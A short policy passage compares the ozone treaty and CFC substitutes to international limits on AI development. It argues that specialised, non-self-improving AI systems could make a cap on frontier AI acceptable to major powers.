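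Ozone loss most closely resembles loss of control over AI, because the damage spreads regardless of who causes it and also reaches the country responsible. The evidence for ozone loss was better, since satellites could photograph the ozone hole, though scientists tied it firmly to CFCs only after governments had signed the treaty limiting them. Also, no government expected refrigerants to give it global dominance. The closest AI equivalent to a CFC substitute would be specialised systems that deliver new medicines and economic growth without automating AI research. If developers could show that such systems provide most of AI's benefits, the superpowers would give up much less by accepting a cap, and a modest trade penalty might then be enough to influence their decision.
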